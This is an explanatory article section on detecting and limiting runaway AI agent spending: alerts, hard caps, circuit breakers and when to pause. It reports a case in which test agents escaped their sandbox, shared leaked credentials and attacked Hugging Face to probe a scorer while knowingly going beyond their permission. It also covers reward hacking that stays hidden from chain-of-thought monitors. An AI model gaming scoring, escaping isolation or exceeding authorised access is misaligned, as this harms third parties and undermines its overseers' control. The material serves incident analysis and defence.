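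Legitimate runs also differ greatly from one another. Steinberger's agents averaged about 200 million tokens a day each, 16 times the daily rate of the 25-hour run, though cached text may have been counted differently in the two cases. A threshold between those rates would have flagged his agents.

If the surge would look the same whichever of the four causes produced it, the operator's best estimate of the cause comes from past surges. Suppose that of the company's last 50 surges, 30 came from new projects, 15 from faults, four from agents exceeding their instructions and one from theft. The probability of theft is then 2%, however steep or expensive the latest surge is. An unfamiliar network address or a repeated sequence of tool calls could change that estimate.

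### Harm that costs almost nothing

Conversely, normal resource use doesn't mean that nothing bad has happened. A command that deletes a customer database can be a few words long, and the reply may be a one-line confirmation. A command that reads the same database might return 5,000 tokens, which the agent then includes in every later call, so the destructive session could easily use fewer tokens than the one that only reads.

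Suppose an agent's sessions average 10 million tokens with a standard deviation of 2 million, and a deletion adds 100 tokens. The deletion shifts the distribution of session totals by 0.00005 standard deviations. If the totals are normally distributed, even a total three standard deviations above the mean would raise the odds that the session included a deletion by only 0.015%, which is too little for any operator to use.

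Leaking credentials uses just as few resources. On July 10, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them where other agents could read them. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 14 working credentials, which at about 40 characters each would fit in well under a kilobyte. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.

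Another agent in the same incident obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. The agent called this a serious ethical risk in its written reasoning, and investigators know of no case in which it deleted or restarted anything. A request to delete a machine would have been about as small as a request to list it.

### Patterns with few innocent explanations

Resource data can still be strong evidence of intent when the pattern of requests suits one purpose and few others, such as many guesses under one private prefix. If half of all attackers produce this pattern and one in 100,000 honest users does, the likelihood ratio is 50,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million suspicion to about 5%. A large bill almost never has a ratio that high, because many ordinary activities are expensive.

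The pattern of guesses shows what someone is doing more reliably than why. A security tester hired by the company would make the same guesses as a thief, and so would a researcher checking whether a provider's customers share a cache. The likelihood ratio between the tester and the thief is therefore 1, so the guesses don't help tell them apart. A signed contract would identify the tester, but resource telemetry doesn't include contracts.

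Operators can also combine weaker signs, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are independent of each other, both when there is theft and when there is not. Suppose use at night, an unfamiliar address and a new choice of model each have a likelihood ratio of 10 for theft. Multiplying them gives 1,000, but a new contractor in another time zone could bring all three, so the true ratio might be hardly higher than for one sign alone.

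### Measuring how much reasoning a model needed

A model that passes a test with suspiciously little effort may be *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, may still look like an honest attempt. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents TRACE, a method for finding such cases.

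The experimenter cuts off the chain of thought partway through, makes the model answer at once and scores the answer. Repeating this at different points shows how early the model could already have obtained the reward. If $\mathbb{E}[\hat R(p)]$ is the expected reward after keeping a fraction $p$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[\hat R(p)]\,dp.$$

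Suppose one model's expected reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the whole chain of thought, for a score of 0.45. Another model's expected reward reaches 0.9 after the first tenth and stays there, for a score of about 0.86. Most of the second model's reasoning added little to its expected reward, which suggests a shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on maths problems that contained a loophole. The version that exploited the loophole obtained high rewards early in its reasoning, while the honest version needed the full chain of thought. The score rose sharply when the hacking began and stayed flat for the honest model. If the reasoning never mentions the loophole, a monitor that only reads the reasoning would have little evidence of the hacking.

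The length of the reasoning did not reflect the hacking model's effort, so an operator could not judge that effort from a token count. TRACE succeeds by rerunning the model, interrupting it and scoring the partial attempts, which requires access to the reasoning and an automatic test of the answer. If the reasoning is cut at every tenth of its length, one pass over all the truncated versions processes 5.5 times as much text as the original reasoning, unless the server caches the shared openings.

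A model may also score highly without hacking, because the problem is easy or because the model remembers the answer from training. The paper therefore classifies a model as hacking by comparing its score on harder problems with a baseline. Many agent tasks, such as writing a market report, have no automatic score.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

The agent that posted the credentials was taking part in ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. But they could install software through an internal server called Artifactory, and they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages through it.

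The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's ordinary monitoring raised several alarms before and after the attack, which lasted until July 13.

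| Date | Signal | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points | Traced it to ExploitGym; the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity that made Artifactory unavailable | Found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions | Stopped active ExploitGym tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

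The June alarm was correct, and responders discovered that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They then had to decide whether this was dangerous. A test of hacking skills normally produces some activity that would look hostile elsewhere, so a port sweep is weaker evidence during such a test than in an accounting department. In July, heavy traffic showed that something was wrong with the server, but staff recognised the break-in from the unauthorised account and the changed settings.

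Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. There was plenty of data to examine, since investigators later counted about 20 million files and folders in the part of Artifactory that held the main message board. They estimated that ordinary use accounted for less than 5% of those that weren't messages. A baseline for how many folders agents create when they install software would probably have exposed this misuse, but not its purpose.

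Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own agents' involvement. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system used a language model to sort security signals, and a correlation between several of them revealed the compromise. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched.

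These records were detailed enough for Hugging Face to recognise an autonomous agent system, but on July 16 it still didn't know which model was involved. It described an "attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement, which was reasonable because a criminal's agents could have left the same records. The two companies found the link to OpenAI when they compared details. Credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

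Hugging Face had the same problem when its staff sent the attack commands to commercial models for analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves.

### What the agents were looking for

METR found in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked. In earlier accounts, their goal was to get the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

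Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. As far as METR could establish, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face partly to look for earlier test runs that would show how the scorer decided.

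Token and byte counts cannot show that belief. For instance, agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file related to CyberGym, a similar test. The download would have been the same size whether they wanted answers to copy or clues about scoring.

METR instead relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and on the messages the agents exchanged. It had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When asked for a single main motive, the classifying agents chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

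These percentages are uncertain because METR did not have time to check the labels closely and the two motives often overlap. A record of an earlier attempt, for example, could contain both an answer and a clue about scoring. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Even with the transcripts, METR and OpenAI emphasised different motives. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

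Task records strongly suggest that impossible assignments drew agents to the message board. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, but the budget alone wouldn't show whether they had become more determined to cheat or had more time to find the board.

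OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI built the system knowing about this incident and gives no false positive rate. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors can make any of these records less reliable.

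### What "intent" means for a model

Saying that an agent wanted information about the scorer could mean several things. On one view, it is a useful description of the agent's behaviour, whatever happens inside the model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*, in which people attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. A chess player who expects a program to protect its queen is using this stance without claiming that the program cares about the game.

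The description works fairly well here, explaining why agents that already had a flag kept working and why they pursued the same information by such different routes. One coordinating agent assigned others to check whether Hugging Face's systems also ran the programs it had to attack in the test. When they found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the possibility, though its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget. The description is also useful for prevention, since removing impossible tasks should make another break-in less likely if those tasks were the reason agents broke in.

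The opposing view is that talk of intent reads too much into learned behaviour. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, and that many joined an existing line of work without much deliberation. OpenAI traced similar habits to training that had rewarded models for reaching their goals through flaws and unintended tools. An agent may therefore probe its surroundings when a task fails because training reinforced that response, without having a real plan. Its chain of thought is also model output and can omit how the model really got its answer, which is the problem TRACE was designed to address.

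Anyone holding either view has to explain what the agents wrote about permission. METR found that agents often stated that they were going beyond what they were supposed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. These statements are evidence against Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have considered their work to be cheating. Knowingly exceeding permission would matter in a person whatever their final goal was, so "no malicious intent" is an incomplete summary even if none of the agents set out to damage Hugging Face.

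Experiments can make the dispute more concrete, because a claim about an agent's intent implies how the agent would behave in other circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside the test. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's coding product reduced this to less than 1% of the original rate. That fits better with a tendency that depends heavily on the setting than with a fixed determination to cheat.

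According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different conditions, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In this case, METR could not test the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

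## Limits and responses when the cause is unknown

An investigation like METR's can take weeks, and the spending may continue the whole time. Operators therefore often have to respond while a fault, a theft and a legitimate project are all still possible. If spending runs at a steady rate $r$, the loss before it ends is

$$L=r\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}).$$

The accounting agent that Help Net Security described spent about $50,000 in an hour, or $833 a minute. If an alarm takes two minutes to go off, a person takes 15 minutes to decide what to do, and suspending the key takes one more, the loss at that rate is $15,000, including $12,500 spent while the person decides. Doubling the detector's speed would save $833, while an automatic pause would save almost all of the $12,500.

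Delay costs more when the rate of spending is rising. If spending starts at $100 an hour and doubles every ten minutes, the first 50 minutes cost about $750, and the next ten minutes cost about the same.

### How late the data arrive

Spending controls differ widely in how quickly they respond. AWS updates its Budgets service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. According to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), customers of that data platform can have their budgets updated hourly if they pay for the extra computing time. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced monthly caps for Google's models that take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, during which customers still pay for what they use. The gateway described in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* checks every request and refuses a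 developer's next one once they pass the cap.

The table shows how much could be spent after the threshold is crossed but before the control takes effect, at the accounting agent's rate and at the average rate of the theft from METR.

| Delay | At $833 a minute | At $29,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Until the next request | The calls in progress, or about $170 for 50 calls | The calls in progress |
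| 10 minutes | $8,300 | $200 |
| 1 hour | $50,000 | $1,200 |
| 8 to 12 hours | $400,000 to $600,000 | $9,700 to $14,500 |

Faster updates don't always help. If the accounting agent's owner had a monthly budget of $200,000 and its lowest alert at 50%, the $50,000 might not have triggered an alert.

### Alerts, hard limits and circuit breakers

An alert notifies someone and lets the work continue. A hard limit stops work at a fixed ceiling on money, steps, depth or time. A circuit breaker stops work when a monitored signal crosses a set level, such as the tenth repeat of the same failed call.

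| Control | Delay | False stops | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Until the data arrive and someone responds | None, though it interrupts staff | Everything spent before a person acts |
| Hard limit | None if software checks before each call; minutes if it relies on cost estimates | Large legitimate jobs, and any other work under the same limit | Waste below the limit, and spending outside its scope |
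| Circuit breaker | Until the signal becomes clear | Legitimate work that resembles a loop, such as polling | Trouble that doesn't change the signal |

Operators can easily confuse alerts with limits because both are set as a dollar amount. OpenAI offers an alert, which sends a notification but lets requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes the service refuse requests. An alert alone would allow an overrun like the Codex user's, $812 against a limit of $600.

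Even a hard limit can have large gaps. In Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project. When estimated spending passes the cap, Google pauses new requests but completes those in progress, and it keeps charging for persistent resources such as running machines. A cap on model calls would not have stopped the intruder who started several 48-processor machines at a victim's expense. If an operator lifts the cap by hand, for example after a false alarm, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

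Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the true maximum to allow for the delay. This is sensible when spending is slow, but at $833 a minute, a company that could afford to lose $10,000 would need a cap of about $1,700 to allow for a ten-minute delay.

A cap can also do damage when it works, because it pauses the service for every program in the project, and recovery can take up to an hour after someone lifts it. If a customer-facing assistant shares the project with a runaway agent, both stop. An attacker could trigger the cap on purpose to take the assistant offline. Narrower limits reduce this risk. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* relays Forcepoint's advice to set separate budgets for keys, users and teams.

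However, the limits have to cover every route to a model. The Codex session that switched to a paid key did so after reaching its subscription limit, so the limit moved its spending to another route.

### When parallel agents share a budget

A spending limit shared by several agents can fail if each agent checks the budget before its call and records the cost afterwards. Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overruns, tested this with three agents running at once. In the version with this flaw, all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, so all three went ahead.

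One remedy is a lock that lets only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. Another is to split the budget in advance. Khan wrote the split version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, but the software reserved 31 to be safe.

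| Budget | Cap | Runs over the cap | Agents that ran | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared, locked | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Split, checked by the compiler | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Split, checked by the compiler | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

The safe versions stayed under the smaller cap by refusing work. Splitting the cap gave each agent 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could start. The locked version allowed only one call, although the cap had room for the actual usage of two.

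The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output. They show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The overshoot was less than a hundredth of a cent. In general, it can't exceed the cost of the calls in progress, so it becomes serious only with many agents or very expensive calls.

For a single agent, a four-line counter that reserved money before each call did as well as the Rust version. The stronger evidence that reservation works is that the Rust version never exceeded its cap or wrongly refused a call in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%.

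Reservation prevents some useful work. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent about four cents. At the same average cost, the full five cents would have paid for 27 tasks.

The guarantee covers reasoning models only if operators first set the provider's own limit on reasoning. Providers bill for hidden reasoning, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer, and the usual limit on output length doesn't restrict it. The guarantee also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the count with the actual bill every few calls reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it.

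### Limits on steps and depth

Developers often limit the number of steps because agent frameworks already provide a setting for it. But steps vary in price, and in one of Khan's tests, agents with step limits spent up to 1,395% of the intended amount. Conversation length explains part of this. At $3 per million input tokens without caching, the agent in the earlier 100-step example would cost about $33. If it started with 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the same 100 steps would cost about $60.

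A step limit is still useful as a backstop when cost data are late or wrong. A depth limit controls how far delegation can spread, and a time limit catches an agent that waits forever while making few calls. None of them replaces a limit on the total cost of the task, including its subagents.

In Forcepoint's simulation of a poisoned source, which SC Media reported, a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker together cut the agent's tool calls from 500 to one. The simulation illustrates how limits work but doesn't measure their benefit. The tool was simulated, and the $10 cost without limits is the chosen ceiling of 500 calls multiplied by an assumed price, so a ceiling of 5,000 calls would have made it $100. Because Forcepoint switched on all three protections at once, the result doesn't show which of them was necessary. It also doesn't show whether the protected agent could still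 do its job, since a research assistant that stops after one call may be useless. Measuring the benefit would require real tools and a set of legitimate research tasks, with a count of how many the limits interrupted.

### Deciding whether to pause

An operator can decide whether to pause an agent without knowing the cause. Let $p$ be the probability that the spending is unwanted, $W$ the money lost while waiting for a person to investigate, and $C$ the cost of pausing a legitimate job. Pausing is the cheaper choice on average when

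$$p>\frac{C}{C+W}.$$

Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $200 and an investigation takes 15 minutes. At the accounting agent's rate, $W$ is $12,500, so pausing is worthwhile if there is more than a 1.6% chance that the spending is unwanted. At $20 an hour, $W$ is only $5, and the operator should be about 98% sure the spending is unwanted before pausing. An alarm with poor precision can therefore justify automatically pausing an agent that is spending quickly, but not a cheap job.

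Pausing can be expensive. If halting a payroll run halfway would cost $50,000 to repair, the operator should be 80% sure before pausing it, even at a spending rate of $833 a minute. The formula leaves out harm that doesn't appear on a bill, such as a deleted database.

### A graded response

In its guidance on agent security, OpenAI recommends stronger controls as the potential impact increases. Some commercial tools already respond in stages. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one from the startup Portal26 that slows agents approaching their budget and can pause or kill those that exceed it. The article covers a product launch and doesn't show how well the tool works.

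| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Risk if the agent is halfway through a change |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Storage and extra copies of private text | Almost none |
| Slow down | The job finishes late | Other programs wait longer and may time out |
| Require approval | The job waits for a person | The data may change before the agent resumes |
| Suspend the key | Everything that uses the key stops | The agent can neither finish nor undo its work |
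| Stop the task | The unsaved work is lost | The change stays half made |

**Preserving logs** should be automatic and start as soon as the alarm goes off. The Codex user lost a request log because it had rotated out, and restarting a machine can erase evidence of a hidden miner. Staff shouldn't have to choose between saving evidence and stopping the loss. In the accounting case, ten minutes of copying by hand would have cost $8,300.

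**Slowing the agent down** is often the best next step because it works against most of the possible causes. Limiting the accounting agent to one call every two seconds would have cut its spending from $833 to about $100 a minute, so taking 15 minutes to decide what to do would have cost about $1,500. The same limit would restrain a thief using the agent's key. If the alarm is false, an honest user only has to wait longer, as with the delays that Mirage adds to counter cache probing. The main danger is that a slowed agent may keep a database locked while other programs time out and retry, which adds to the load.

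**Requiring approval** is more useful when the worry is what an agent might do next. It can stop a deletion that uses almost no tokens. It can't stop a thief who calls the model directly, since those calls don't pass through the agent's software. If nearly all requests turn out to be harmless, people may start to approve them by habit. After a long wait for approval, the agent should read the data again before acting, because someone may have corrected the ledger in the meantime.

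**Suspending the key** stops both a faulty agent and a thief, and staff can reverse it. It also stops every other program that shares the key, which is a good reason to give each agent its own. Help Net Security reports that the resale service Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had revoked their keys. But some intruders had created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. PPC Land reports that one developer saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key. Late billing might explain this, so staff should check whether new requests are still arriving before concluding that the suspension failed.

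**Stopping the task** is hardest to reverse when the agent is partway through a change. If it is stopped after subtracting $10,000 from one account but before adding it to another, the books no longer balance, and restarting the task from the beginning could subtract the money twice. A database transaction avoids this by applying both changes or neither.

Longer jobs can use a pattern called a saga, which divides the work into small steps and gives each one an action that reverses it. Khan suggests it for budgets shared between machines, and it could also be used for an agent's other work. Ordinary software should carry out the reversals, because an agent whose key is suspended can't call the model to work out what to undo. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so those are good points to require approval first.

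A halted task should also produce a clear report. According to Anthropic, when Claude reaches an organisation's spending limit in a team conversation, it tells the requester that it couldn't finish, and the requester can ask an administrator to raise the limit. For an agent that edits records, the report should also list the changes already made. Software can produce that list from the tool log without relying on the agent's account.

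### Who needs to see the alarm

Finance staff see the bill, security staff see the traffic, and the agent's developer may be the only person who knows what the job should cost. Google Cloud sends spending-cap alerts to billing administrators and project owners, and customers can't change the recipients, so a security team gets the alerts only if a member holds one of those roles or someone forwards them.

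AWS allows up to ten email addresses for each alert, but sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period. If a legitimate project triggers a monthly budget's alert on the 5th, a theft on the 20th won't trigger it again.

A useful alert goes to all three groups and names the key, the task, the current rate of spending and someone with permission to stop the task. The records must also distinguish an agent from the employee whose account it uses. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, advises them to check this and whether the records reach the system where the security team collects its logs.

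Many companies seem unprepared. Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million in the US, the UK and India. Only 32% said their organisation had breakers that automatically stop an agent stuck in a loop, which made these the least common safeguard in the survey. Some 46% had defined a point at which a person steps in for most of their workflows.

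Cognizant has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells a product for controlling AI costs, which the article promotes at the end. The most striking figure, that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, is the least informative, because agents' costs vary so much between identical runs that almost any regular user would have seen this happen. The share that reported a material effect on budgets or operations, 36%, is more relevant. The figure for breakers could be too low if finance managers don't know what engineers have installed. The article also doesn't compare losses at companies with and without breakers.

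### What detailed logs cost in privacy

Counts of tokens, calls and costs are enough to trigger most limits, but finding the cause usually requires reading the prompts and tool results, which may contain medical details, passwords or a company's source code. Each call's input repeats the earlier conversation, so a log of full inputs stores the same text many times. In the 100-step example, a patient's name in the opening instructions would be logged 100 times. The full log would hold 10.9 million tokens, or about 44 megabytes, although only about 210,000 of those tokens are distinct.

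An operator can store each new piece of text once and link later calls to it. It can also keep the text encrypted for a short period, such as 24 hours, and delete it unless an alarm goes off. The period must be longer than the slowest alarm's delay, so an operator that relies on daily billing data has to keep everyone's text longer than one with a live gateway.

Staff access to session text needs limits as well. If only 1% of alarms are correct, staff who open the text behind every alarm will read 99 harmless sessions for each attack they find. They can look at the counts, the sequence of tool names and the network addresses first, and open the text only if those leave the cause unclear.
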